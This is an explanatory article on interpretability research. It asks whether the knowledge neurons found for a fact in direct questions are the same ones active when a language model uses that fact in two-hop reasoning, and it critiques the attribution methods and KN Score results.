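# Do the same neurons carry a fact in direct questions and in multi-step reasoning?

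## Facts, neurons and the assumption that connects them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one fragment at a time. It learns many facts from the text it is trained on, so it can answer "Who chairs General Motors?" with "Mary Barra" without looking anything up. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, have traced individual facts to small groups of neurons. Some then measure the activity of those neurons while the model answers a question that requires the fact only as an intermediate step.

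"Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" is such a question. General Motors makes the Holden Caprice, so the answer is again Mary Barra. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, present it as a case in which a model answers wrongly because it fails to retrieve who chairs General Motors. To detect such failures, they first use direct questions to locate the neurons for a fact. When those neurons are less active during the multi-step question, they infer that the model recalled the fact poorly or not at all. This inference assumes that the model uses the same neurons for the fact in both questions. If the multi-step question draws on other neurons, low activity in the first group is not evidence of failed recall, and the model may have gone wrong elsewhere.

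### Facts and the questions that use them

Researchers usually write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (General Motors, chairperson, Mary Barra). A single-hop query names the subject and has the object as its answer. The wording can vary widely. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT write more than five versions for each fact, such as "Who is the head of General Motors?" for this one.

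A two-hop query needs two linked facts, here (Holden Caprice, manufacturer, General Motors) and (General Motors, chairperson, Mary Barra). Researchers call General Motors the bridge entity because it is the object of the first fact and the subject of the second. The query only describes it, as "the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice". *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) treats each relation as a function. If *r*₁ takes the starting entity *e*₁ to the bridge entity *e*₂, and *r*₂ takes *e*₂ to the answer, then the answer to the single-hop query is *r*₂(*e*₂) and the answer to the two-hop query is *r*₂(*r*₁(*e*₁)). The two expressions have the same value, but only the single-hop query names the bridge entity.

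A model can reach the answer in several ways. It can write out intermediate steps first, which is called a chain of thought. Once it has written "the manufacturer is General Motors", the name is in the text and the remaining question is close to a single-hop query. If the model answers at once, it can identify General Motors within its own computation, which Yang and colleagues call latent multi-hop reasoning. It can also take a shortcut that skips at least one of the facts, perhaps because the training text often put Mary Barra's name near the names of General Motors cars. Yang and colleagues think that several routes may contribute to a single answer, from plain co-occurrence of words to real two-step inference. A correct answer therefore does not show that the model used both facts, which is a major reason to look at neurons.

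### Where the neurons sit

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Mistral 7B, one of the models Wang and colleagues studied, has 32. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the end of a question can include information from an earlier mention of "General Motors". The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the incoming vector, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream. The model uses the final total to compute probabilities for the next token.

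The neurons in question are the units of the feed-forward block. If we leave out constant terms, the output of the block for an incoming vector *x* is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i a_i\,v_i,\qquad a_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$$

Training gives each neuron *i* two fixed vectors, *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ. The product *x*·*k*ᵢ measures how well the input *x* matches *k*ᵢ, and the nonlinear function *f* turns that match into the neuron's activation, *a*ᵢ. The neuron then adds *v*ᵢ, scaled by *a*ᵢ, to the residual stream. Mistral 7B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, about 459,000 in all. This way of writing the block comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Recent work still uses it, including *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026).

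A neuron always writes the same output vector, scaled by its activation, so it makes sense to ask whether one neuron serves two questions. Its activation, however, is specific to one position in one text. In models that generate text, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, and *Back Attention* (2025) applies this to two-hop prompts. In "The Holden Caprice's manufacturer is" and "The Holden Caprice's manufacturer's chairperson is", every neuron has exactly the same activation at the word "manufacturer", because the texts are identical up to that point. Comparing activations is therefore informative only at later positions, such as the one where the model produces its answer. Layers also run in order, so within one pass through the network, nothing the model works out in layer 20 can reach a neuron in layer 10.

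### The knowledge neuron thesis

The formula resembles a lookup in a memory, with *k*ᵢ as the key that an input may match and *v*ᵢ as the value that comes back. Geva and colleagues tested this resemblance on a 16-layer model. They drew 160 neurons at random, collected the 25 stretches of text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron in layer 13, for example, responded to text that ends in a range of times. In the upper layers, the value vectors tended weakly to favour the word that came next in such texts. They did so for about 3.5% of neurons at most, which is still far above chance. Hundreds of neurons were active in a layer at a time, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's combined output favoured a word that none of its neurons favoured alone.

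In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that feed-forward blocks store facts and that a few neurons express each one. Others now call this the knowledge neuron thesis. They tested BERT, an older 12-layer transformer that fills in blanks, on prompts like "The capital of Ireland is __". Using an attribution method, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the correct answer, and identified about four knowledge neurons per fact. Setting these neurons' activations to zero (ablation) cut that probability by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland were most active on web sentences that state it and least active on sentences that only mention Dublin and Ireland together.

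All of this concerns sentences that ask for or express a single fact. Dai and colleagues explicitly left open whether a transformer can use its stored knowledge more generally, "such as for reasoning".

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also object to the thesis in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*. They applied the same attribution method to grammar in BERT and traced the grammatical number of "this" and "that" to one neuron and that of "these" and "those" to another, much as Dai and colleagues had traced facts. They call the thesis "at best, an oversimplification" and think that the weights hold "token expression patterns", which do not amount to knowledge. Their objection weakens the inference from "this neuron contributes to the answer" to "this neuron holds the fact", but the selected neurons remain as relevant to the answer as before. Chen, Cao and colleagues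 (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, dispute the idea that a fact has one fixed set of neurons and argue that for many facts the set depends on the wording of the question.

### The invariance assumption

Wang and colleagues apply the thesis to reasoning. They use single-hop queries to locate the neurons for each fact, then record the mean activation of those neurons, which they call the KN Score, while Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B answer two-hop queries. They assume that knowledge neurons "remain consistent across different application contexts", so that the same neurons indicate a fact in both single-hop and reasoning queries. They call this assumption "a cornerstone for subsequent experiments".

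Dai and colleagues made the weaker assumption that differently worded prompts for one fact share its true knowledge neurons, and used it to filter out neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words. But every rewording of "Who chairs General Motors?" contains the name General Motors. The Holden question does not, so the feed-forward blocks receive different input from the first layer on. Even if all the paraphrases shared exactly the same neurons, that would only modestly support the wider assumption.

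In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report a small check of what they call their basic assumptions. They took the neurons of (France, capital, Paris) and compared the KN Score across sentences that all lead the model to "Paris" as the next word. In Llama 2 7B the score was about 2.0 for "The capital of France is" and a close variant, against 1.1 to 1.4 for sentences about subjects such as the Louvre, the Seine and the Eiffel Tower. The ordering was the same in the other two models. So the activity of these neurons depends on more than the word "Paris". But the assumption is about sentences that make France a bridge entity, such as "The capital of the country where Molière was born is", and the check included only direct sentences.

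Researchers can also avoid the assumption by looking for neurons on the two-hop question itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

### Four meanings of "the same neurons"

"The same neurons" can mean the same selection, where an attribution method run separately on each query returns the same set. It can mean similar activation, where the neurons reach a similar level in both queries. It can mean shared causal need, where removing the neurons makes the model lose both answers. Or it can mean shared storage, where both answers rely on the same weights and the two-hop answer does not come from a second copy of the fact elsewhere in the network.

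Dai and colleagues' data show that a neuron can be highly active without the model needing it to give the correct answer. For comparison, they also picked neurons by activation alone, and zeroing these lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.47%. These neurons were almost as active on randomly chosen text.

It is harder to tell whether a neuron stores a fact or only influences the answer. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) repeated the attribution procedure on the last layer of GPT-2 Small and found eight neurons that each appeared in the results for at least 16 of his 20 prompts, regardless of the fact. Setting a prompt's 20 top-ranked neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh compares such neurons to highway signs, because changing a sign redirects traffic even though the sign doesn't store the destination.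 Twenty prompts and one layer of a very small model are weak evidence about the models that Wang and colleagues used, but the distinction between influence and storage doesn't depend on whether his result holds up.

An invented model with a few neurons illustrates the differences. It answers "Mary Barra" when that answer's score is above 3, the highest score of any other answer. Neurons A and B each add 2 points to the "Mary Barra" score per unit of activation. On the direct question, A has activation 2 and B has activation 1, so the score is 6 and their mean activation is 1.5. Removing both neurons lowers the score to 0, and the model no longer answers "Mary Barra". Neuron C, in a later layer, also adds 2 points per unit but is inactive on this question. An attribution method that keeps the two largest contributors therefore selects A and B.

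In the Holden question, suppose that A and B behave exactly as before, while C, which holds a second copy of the fact, reaches activation 3. The largest contributors are now C with 6 points and A with 4, so the method selects a different set of neurons. If we zero A and B, the score is still 6 and the model still answers correctly, so A and B are no longer necessary. Part of the answer now comes from C's weights, but a researcher who read only the activations of A and B would report perfect agreement between the two questions.

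Suppose instead that C stays inactive and that A and B fall to 1 and 0.8, a 40% drop in their mean activation. The score is 3.6, which is enough for the right answer. The method selects A and B again, the answer still depends on them, and the fact is still stored in the same weights. Someone looking only at activations would think that recall had largely failed.

A last variation replaces A, B and C with a neuron D that adds 2 points to the name of any company chair. Attention adds another 2 points to Mary Barra's name specifically. With D at activation 1, her total is 4, and without D it is 2, which is too low to win. If this happens in both questions, D meets the criteria of selection, activation and causal need for being "the same neuron". But D contains nothing about General Motors, and the 2 points from attention, which do carry the fact, could come from different weights in each question.

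Wang and colleagues cannot be assuming equal activation, since they set out to measure a change in activation. For a lower KN Score to mean weaker recall, the attribution method has to select the same neurons for both kinds of query, and the model has to need those neurons in both. Their wording covers both points, since they call the neurons "responsible for the expression" of a fact and say the same set indicates it everywhere. A researcher could test the first point by running the attribution method again on the two-hop query, and the second by ablating the neurons during that query. Storage is the most demanding of the four to test, because a researcher has to change the weights that seem to hold the fact and then see whether the two-hop answer changes too.

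## How the neurons of a fact are located, and how stable the result is

To test whether two kinds of question use the same neurons, researchers first need a way to locate a fact's neurons for one kind. The usual method comes from Dai and colleagues, who adapted integrated gradients, a general technique for dividing a network's output among the parts that produced it. Their method scores every neuron on one wording of a question, discards the low scorers, repeats this for other wordings, and keeps the neurons that enough wordings share. Each stage involves a choice that affects which neurons are selected.

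### Scoring one neuron

Suppose a model is answering "Who chairs General Motors?" and neuron *i* has the activation $\bar w_i$. A researcher can overwrite that activation with another value *w*, let the rest of the network run as usual, and record the probability *P*(*w*) of the correct answer. The neuron's attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i)=\bar w_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\,d\alpha$$

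The fraction α moves the neuron from zero to its actual activation. At each point the derivative gives a slope: how fast the probability changes as the activation changes. The integral averages the slopes along the way, and multiplying by $\bar w_i$ converts the average slope into a change in probability. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network, so Dai and colleagues average the slopes at *m* = 20 equally spaced points:

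$$\widetilde{\mathrm{Attr}}(w_i)=\frac{\bar w_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar w_i\right)}{\partial w_i}$$

For example, in the invented model above, neuron A has activation 2 on the direct question and adds 4 points to the score of "Mary Barra". Neuron B adds 2 points, and the best rival answer has a score of 3. If these are the only two answers, the standard conversion from scores to probabilities gives "Mary Barra" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-(s-3)})$, where *s* is its score. If B is held fixed and A's activation is set to *w*, then *s* = 2*w* + 2.

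| A's activation | Probability of "Mary Barra" | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.269 | 0.393 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.393 |
| 1.5 | 0.881 | 0.210 |
| 2.0 | 0.953 | 0.090 |

The 20 points lie at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.0. The average slope there is 0.334, which gives A a score of 0.334 × 2 = 0.668. Integrating avoids the error of using only the slope at the actual activation, which would give A a score of 0.090 × 2 = 0.18. At that activation the model already gives its answer a probability close to 1, so a small change in A makes little difference, even though the answer depends heavily on A.

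### What the score measures

The integral has a simpler value than its form suggests. Substituting *u* = α$\bar w_i$ turns it into an integral of the slope from zero up to the actual activation, so

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i)=\int_0^{\bar w_i}P'(u)\,du=P(\bar w_i)-P(0)$$

The first term is the model's ordinary probability for the correct answer, and the second is that probability when only this neuron is set to zero. The attribution score as written therefore equals the drop in probability from ablating the neuron alone. For A, the drop is 0.953 − 0.269 = 0.684, and the 20-step sum came within 0.016 of it. For B, the drop is 0.953 − 0.731 = 0.222.

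If that were the whole story, the gradients would be a detour, since an ablation takes one run of the model and the sum takes 20. They become worthwhile when a researcher scales all the neurons of a layer together. One backward pass (the computation that yields the slopes) then gives a slope for every neuron in the layer, and 20 passes give all of their scores. But the score now has a different meaning:

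$$\mathrm{Attr}^{\text{layer}}(w_i)=\bar w_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w_1,\dots,\alpha\bar w_n)}{\partial w_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores add up to the drop from zeroing the entire layer, but an individual score may no longer match the effect of ablating that neuron. If A and B are in the same layer, A's score falls from 0.684 to 0.603 and B's rises from 0.222 to 0.302. A still ranks above B here, but the ranking could change when many neurons interact.

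Published running times suggest that researchers scale whole layers at once. BERT, the model that Dai and colleagues studied, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. Scoring the neurons one at a time for a fact with nine wordings, at 20 steps per wording, would take about 6.6 million gradient computations. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds for such a fact on V100 graphics processors, which would mean about half a million computations a second, far more than that hardware can do. Scaling one layer at a time takes only 2,160 computations, which fits the reported time. Chen and colleagues needed about five minutes per search in Llama 3 8B, where scoring the roughly 459,000 neurons one at a time would take over nine million computations for a single wording. Running times are indirect evidence about code, but it is hard to see how either group could have been so fast without scaling many neurons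 at once. If they did, the scores behind their results are not single-neuron ablation effects, and whether the selected neurons matter to the answer has to be tested separately, as Dai and colleagues did by zeroing them.

### From scores to a set of neurons

For each wording, Dai and colleagues keep every neuron whose score exceeds 0.2 times the highest score. In the example the cut-off is about 0.14, so both A and B pass. At first, they then require a neuron to pass for more than 70% of the wordings. They raise or lower this threshold in steps of 5 percentage points, separately for each relation, until facts have between two and five neurons on average.

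The tuning in the last step guarantees an average of about four neurons per fact, although that average has often been cited as evidence that facts are highly localized. A looser sharing requirement gives a larger set. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang and colleagues set the requirement at 20% and get averages of 22 to 28 neurons per fact. A neuron that must appear for more than 20% of five wordings needs to appear for only two. So some of the neurons they expect to find again in a two-hop query may not appear for most wordings of the direct question.

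The choice of wordings also matters. The open-source repository *knowledge neurons*, which replicates the method and extends it to GPT-style models, demonstrates it with seven sentences meant to express the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Two of them are instead about where the Eiffel Tower stands and which French city has the most inhabitants. All seven have the answer "Paris", so a filter built on those two would favour neurons for the word "Paris" over neurons for the fact. As a remedy, the repository's list of planned work includes adding negative examples that express a different fact in the same way.

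The sets of neurons that Dai and colleagues found differ between facts. Out of about four neurons per fact, two facts with different relations shared 0.09 on average, while two with the same relation shared 1.23. Perhaps a third of the neurons found for "General Motors, chairperson, Mary Barra" might therefore also be found for the chair of another company. When they selected neurons by activation alone, facts with different relations shared 1.92 on average.

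A further complication is that the original method assumes a one-word answer, while "Mary Barra" takes at least two tokens. Wang and colleagues compute a score for each token of the answer and average them. For an answer of *n* tokens,

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bar w_{i,k}\int_0^1\frac{\partial P_k(\beta\,\bar w_{i,k})}{\partial w_i}\,d\beta$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability of the *k*-th correct token, given the question and whatever the model has generated so far, and $\bar w_{i,k}$ is the neuron's activation at that point. The *knowledge neurons* repository also averages over the tokens. Averaging can blur the distinction between recalling a fact and finishing a name. Suppose a neuron contributes nothing to "Mary" but raises the probability of "Barra" by 0.6 when "Mary" comes before it. Its score is 0.3, which may well be high enough for selection, although the neuron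 need not carry any information about General Motors.

### When only the wording changes

Filtering across wordings makes sense only if the wordings have neurons in common. Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 27,610 entries from ParaRel, the same collection of fill-in-the-blank prompts that Dai and colleagues had used. For a fact with *k* wordings, let $M_j$ be the number of neurons that the method selects for at least *j* of them. The strict consistency score is the share of all selected neurons that appear for every wording:

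$$CS_{\text{strict}}=\frac{M_k}{M_1}$$

This is a harsh measure, because one faulty search can remove a neuron from the numerator. Their experiments therefore use a relaxed form, which counts any neuron that appears for at least two wordings:

$$CS=\frac{M_2}{M_1}$$

If three wordings yield the neuron sets {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {B, E}, the strict score is 1/5, because only one of the five neurons, B, appears in all three sets. The relaxed score is 2/5, because A and B each appear in more than one set.

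Chen and colleagues call a fact inconsistent when its relaxed score is below 0.1. They located neurons with three methods, the first of which is Dai and colleagues' own. The second, adapted from another technique, begins the integration from the question with one word masked out. The third begins from the neuron's activation on a meaningless sentence made of end-of-text markers, where Dai and colleagues begin from zero. With Dai and colleagues' method, 44% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 60% in Llama 2 7B and 84% in Llama 3 8B. The shares that were inconsistent under all three methods were 42%, 55% and 77%. When Chen and colleagues replaced 0.1 with a cut-off computed from the data to separate high from low scores as sharply as possible, these shares were 53%, 70% and 70%.

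This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, since all three methods integrate gradients and could share a weakness. The paper's supporting statistical test adds no evidence. It finds a highly significant difference in consistency score between consistent and inconsistent facts, but the paper formed those groups by splitting facts on the same score, so with thousands of facts a significant difference was almost certain.

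A low score is also compatible with substantial overlap between wordings. The denominator counts every neuron that any wording selects, and ParaRel has eight or nine wordings per relation. If a fact has nine wordings and each selects nine neurons, four common to all the wordings and five that no other wording selects, the union has 4 + 45 = 49 neurons and the score is 4/49, or about 0.08. The fact counts as inconsistent even though nearly half of every set is the same. Inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B averaged 0.03. By the same arithmetic, about a fifth of each set could recur in all nine wordings. The scores show that wording has a large effect on which neurons are selected, but they do not show whether a modest common core exists.

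An erasure experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to answering that. They located the neurons for one wording, set the corresponding feed-forward weights to zero, and checked whether the model still answered that wording and the others. In the table, a score of 1 means the model failed every time, and a score of 0 means erasure had no effect.

| Model | Facts | Failure on the same wording | Failure on other wordings |
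|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | consistent | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | inconsistent | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | consistent | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | inconsistent | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | consistent | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | inconsistent | 0.34 | 0.04 |

For consistent facts in Llama 3 8B, the damage from erasing the neurons carried over fully to other wordings. For inconsistent facts, it hardly carried over (0.04 against 0.30). The search had not simply failed for inconsistent facts, since their neurons were no less relevant to the wording used to find them than those for consistent facts. I don't think the table shows that the neurons carry the whole fact, because erasing them in the two Llama models disrupted only about a third of the answers, even on the original wording.

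Zeroing the neurons of all wordings at once raised the failure rate on other wordings of inconsistent facts to 0.40 in Llama 3 8B, but at a high price. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 105%, and its score on unrelated questions fell to 0.50. A more careful selection did better. Chen and colleagues gave each neuron a score that rewards a high average across wordings and penalizes variation between them:

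$$CAS=0.7\,\mu-0.3\,\sigma$$

where μ is the neuron's mean score over the wordings and σ its standard deviation. Erasing the neurons that rank high on this measure caused failures on other wordings at a rate of 0.30, with perplexity up by only 9%. That is as good as the result for consistent facts. It suggests that many "inconsistent" facts do have neurons that matter across wordings, and that a search on a single wording tends to miss them.

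### Neurons that belong to the query

Chen and colleagues propose replacing the idea that a fact has fixed neurons with query localization, in which the neurons belong to the query and attention selects which of them become active.

For the first part, they suppressed or amplified several sets of neurons and measured the change in the probability of the answer to one wording. The sets were the wording's own neurons, different combinations of the other wordings' neurons, and random neurons. The wording's own neurons had a strong effect for every kind of fact. For inconsistent facts, the other wordings' neurons had a much weaker effect, and the effect was especially weak for neurons common to all the other wordings. The gap between the wording's own neurons and those of the other wordings was smaller for consistent facts.

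For the second part, they looked for positions in the text that receive a lot of attention, which they call knowledge synapses, and suppressed the attention to them. The activation of the wording's own neurons and the probability of the answer both fell markedly, while the neurons of other wordings and random neurons changed little. That contrast favours the idea of selection, but the intervention affected most of the attention. A position qualifies if it receives more than 0.3 times the average, so the qualifying positions together hold over 70% of the total. Because every feed-forward neuron depends on the information that attention brings to its position, suppressing that much attention would weaken a fact's neurons even if the same neurons served every wording.

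If query localization is right, the Holden Caprice question is one more query, and there is no reason to expect it to share its neurons with "Who chairs General Motors?". The experiments do not test this directly because they include no two-hop queries. They test an easier case, in which every wording names the subject of the fact, and the selected neurons still differed for most facts in Llama 3 8B. Anyone who relies on the invariance assumption needs to explain why moving from a direct question to a reasoning question should matter less than rewording a direct question. The success of the averaged score suggests a possible defence, using only neurons that matter consistently across many wordings.

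### Several neurons for one fact

Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by the same group on degenerate knowledge neurons, which are several neurons, or sets of neurons, that redundantly encode the same fact. A model with such neurons can lose one set and still answer. The term "degenerate" comes from biology, where it describes different parts that can do the same job.

Attribution can miss neurons that are redundant. Suppose that in the invented model, neurons A and C each add 8 points to the score of "Mary Barra", and the rival answer still scores 3. With both neurons active, the probability of "Mary Barra" is almost 1. Zeroing either one lowers it only to 0.993, because the other is more than enough on its own. Zeroing both lowers it to 0.047. The original formula gives each neuron an attribution score of only 0.007, so a search would probably discard both, although together they account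 for nearly all of the answer's probability.

Scaling a whole layer solves this only if A and C are in the same layer, since each then receives half of the joint effect, or about 0.48. If they are in different layers, C preserves the answer while the researcher scales A's layer, and A preserves it while the researcher scales C's. The same problem arises if a fact has a second copy in later layers, which two-hop reasoning may require. A search on the direct question could miss that copy even if it were active while the model answers that question.

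Redundancy may also explain part of the instability across wordings. Suppose another wording leaves A at 8 points but reduces C to 1. A's score by the original formula rises from 0.007 to 0.88, because C can no longer replace it. If a wording reduced A instead, C would get the high score. The selected neurons would then change completely between these two wordings, even though both neurons encode the fact throughout. A fact can therefore stay in the same few places and still get low consistency scores. Searches that remove neurons in pairs or groups could help distinguish this case from one where the fact's location changes with the wording.

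### Influence and storage

A more basic objection is that attribution finds neurons that influence an answer, which does not prove that they store the fact. Niu and colleagues used the same procedure to find neurons for grammatical number in BERT. It identified the same singular neuron in 93% of the word pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and the same plural neuron in every pair with "these" or "those". These results are at least as consistent as any the method has produced for facts, yet few people would say that BERT retrieves from memory the fact that "these" is plural. A consistent result for Dublin therefore cannot by itself show that the model has a stored record about Ireland.

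Dai and colleagues said in 2021 that their method also applies to other kinds of knowledge, so the existence of grammatical neurons does not contradict them. Because the method measures neurons' influence on a prediction, it should find influential neurons for anything a model predicts.

Balogh goes further and disputes that the selected neurons help the answer at all, though only for one layer of one model. He had already identified 27 neurons in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small that seem to regulate how strongly the block affects the output. Several of them push the output towards common words such as "the" and "and". When he ran the attribution method on 20 factual prompts, an average of 7.3 of the 20 top-ranked neurons for each prompt belonged to this group, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. He concedes that the comparison with chance is too generous, since neurons that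 regulate the output are bound to be influential, and he gives more weight to the recurrence of the same neurons across prompts.

The rise of 8 percentage points that he found after zeroing the top 20 neurons was spread across most prompts. The probability of the right answer rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, barely changed for two, and fell for one. His explanation is that attention has already brought the factual answer into the residual stream by the last layer, and that these neurons partly drown it out with common words. In a small further test, he copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt to another's for five pairs of capitals, but the capital did not transfer in any of them.

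The rise is puzzling given the equality derived above. Under the original formula, zeroing a single neuron with a positive score lowers the probability of the answer. Zeroing twenty such neurons together could raise it only if they interacted strongly. The result would be easier to understand if the neurons were ranked by the absolute value of their scores, or if the scores came from scaling the whole layer. In either case, it would be evidence more of how an implementation ranks neurons than of how neurons that truly support an answer behave.

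Balogh's claim is also narrow. He studied GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion in the Llama models. He examined its last layer closely but two others only in outline, and he found no comparable group of regulating neurons in any earlier layer. He accepts other researchers' evidence that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers promote the correct answer, and he leaves open whether the neurons Dai and colleagues identified in BERT store facts.

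Several results support the original method. In BERT, zeroing the selected neurons lowered the probability of the right answer, the opposite of what Balogh saw. The *knowledge neurons* repository reproduced this effect and the corresponding effect of amplifying the neurons, although suppressing them disturbed unrelated facts somewhat more than in the original. The neurons selected in BERT were also mostly specific to a relation, whereas eight of Balogh's appeared for nearly every prompt. Chen and colleagues accept many of the criticisms but defend neurons as the most natural unit of study and the easiest to verify and apply. They attribute the thesis's weaknesses to its assuming that a fact's neurons are fixed and neglecting attention.

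These replies support the claim that attribution can find neurons with a real and fairly specific effect on an answer. They do not show whether those neurons store the fact, and by Balogh's highway-sign argument, neither does a successful edit. The recurring neurons also complicate a comparison between direct and reasoning questions. Neurons that regulate every answer would appear in both searches and make the two questions look alike, even if different neurons carried the fact in each. A comparison therefore has to check how many neurons the two-hop query shares with an unrelated fact, and ideally with another fact that has the same relation, before counting any overlap as evidence of invariance.

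## Measuring recall during two-step questions with neurons found in direct questions

In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang and colleagues used direct questions to find knowledge neurons, then recorded their activity while models answered about a thousand two-hop queries. They wanted to know why a model so often answers such a query wrongly when it knows both facts it needs.

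### The questions

They built a dataset called TFRKN (Two-hop Factual Reasoning for Knowledge Neurons) from Wikidata, a public database of triplets. They took the 500 entities with the most page views over a year, kept triplets with hand-picked relations such as chairperson or official language, and joined pairs of triplets that share an entity, called the bridge entity. They then told ChatGPT to turn each pair into a two-hop query without mentioning the bridge entity. The dataset has 4,550 items and 213 combinations of relations.

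A model cannot recall who chairs General Motors if it never learned this, so Wang and colleagues kept only the items for which all three of their instruction-tuned models answered every fact correctly when asked directly. That left 1,072 items, less than a quarter of the dataset. Without a chain of thought, Mistral answered 64% of these two-hop queries correctly, Llama 2 answered 47% and Llama 3 answered 69%.

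Newer and much larger models also have difficulty combining two facts they know. According to *ImplicitHop* (2026), recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their reasoning mode switched off answer only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, although they know every fact involved. The questions differ from those in TFRKN, so the figures cannot be used to compare the 2024 models with the 2026 ones.

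### The KN Score

For each item, Wang and colleagues located one set of neurons for the first fact (who makes the Holden Caprice) and another for the second (who chairs General Motors). If ω is one of these sets, |ω| the number of neurons in it and *a*ᵢ(*q*) the activation of neuron *i* on query *q*, the KN Score is a plain average:

$$\text{KN Score}(\omega\mid q)=\frac{1}{|\omega|}\sum_{i\in\omega}a_i(q)$$

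They computed it on the direct questions as a baseline, then on the two-hop query under three conditions: no chain of thought, the instruction "Let's think step by step" (zero-shot), and a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot). The table gives the baseline scores and the percentage changes from them.

| Model | Fact | Direct question | Two-hop, no chain of thought | Two-hop, zero-shot | Two-hop, few-shot |
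|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | first | 2.44 | −10.8% | +11.6% | +17.4% |
| Mistral 7B | second | 2.61 | −11.8% | −8.5% | +2.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | first | 2.01 | −13.2% | −2.5% | +1.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | second | 1.89 | −8.2% | −8.3% | +2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | first | 1.70 | −10.8% | +11.2% | +13.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | second | 1.72 | −9.0% | +6.2% | +7.3% |

Without a chain of thought, all six scores fall by 8% to 13%. They all rise above the baseline with worked examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that models recall facts less well when they have to reason with them, and that writing out the steps restores recall.

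The average gives every neuron the same weight, so a drop in neurons that barely affect the answer counts as much as a drop in the most influential ones. The formula has no index for the token position, although a neuron has a separate activation at each position. It also describes a simpler feed-forward block than these models have. In Llama and Mistral models, the block multiplies the activation in the formula by a second number computed from the same input before adding the neuron's output to the residual stream. A neuron's KN Score can therefore fall while its effect on the residual stream grows.

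### Two explanations for a lower score

The neurons' activity may have fallen because the model recalled the fact more weakly, or because it recalled the fact partly through neurons that the search on direct questions did not select. Even a perfect measurement of the activity would not distinguish between these explanations.

In the invented model from the first section, neurons A and B have activations 2 and 1 on the direct question, so the KN Score is 1.5 and "Mary Barra" gets 6 points. Suppose the activations fall to 1.8 and 0.84 on the Holden question, which lowers the KN Score by 12% to 1.32. If no other neuron contributes, the name gets 5.28 points, and recall is weaker. But if neuron C, which the search missed, has activation 0.5 and adds another point, the name gets 6.28 points, more than on the direct question, even though the KN Score is still 1.32.

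The invariance assumption rules out any contribution from C without a measurement. Under that assumption, a lower score can only mean weaker recall, and Wang and colleagues interpret all six drops this way. But there is some reason to think other neurons do contribute. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* reports that models tend to retrieve knowledge about the unnamed subject from deeper feed-forward layers in multi-hop tasks than in single-hop questions.

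The choice of baseline makes some fall in scores likely. Wang and colleagues selected the neurons because they contributed strongly to the answers to direct questions, then compared the two-hop scores with the scores on direct questions. A group selected for high scores in one setting usually scores somewhat lower in the next, so part of the fall of 8% to 13% could come from this selection alone. Direct questions that weren't used to select the neurons would make a fairer baseline.

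If weak recall were the main cause of wrong answers, the scores should fall further on the questions that a model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues average right and wrong answers together, so their figures cannot show whether this happens. The scores fall by similar amounts in all three models, although the models' accuracy ranges from 47% to 69%. Llama 2 answers 17 percentage points fewer questions correctly than Mistral, but its two falls average 10.7%, slightly less than Mistral's 11.3%. These results show no sign of a correlation between accuracy and the size of the fall, though three models are too few to establish one.

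Models can also fail when recall succeeds. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier analyses in which the model correctly retrieves the bridge entity but its higher layers often don't use it. *Back Attention* describes a case in which information about the bridge entity reaches the end of the query so strongly that the model gives that entity as its answer. A model with this problem would answer the Holden question with "General Motors".

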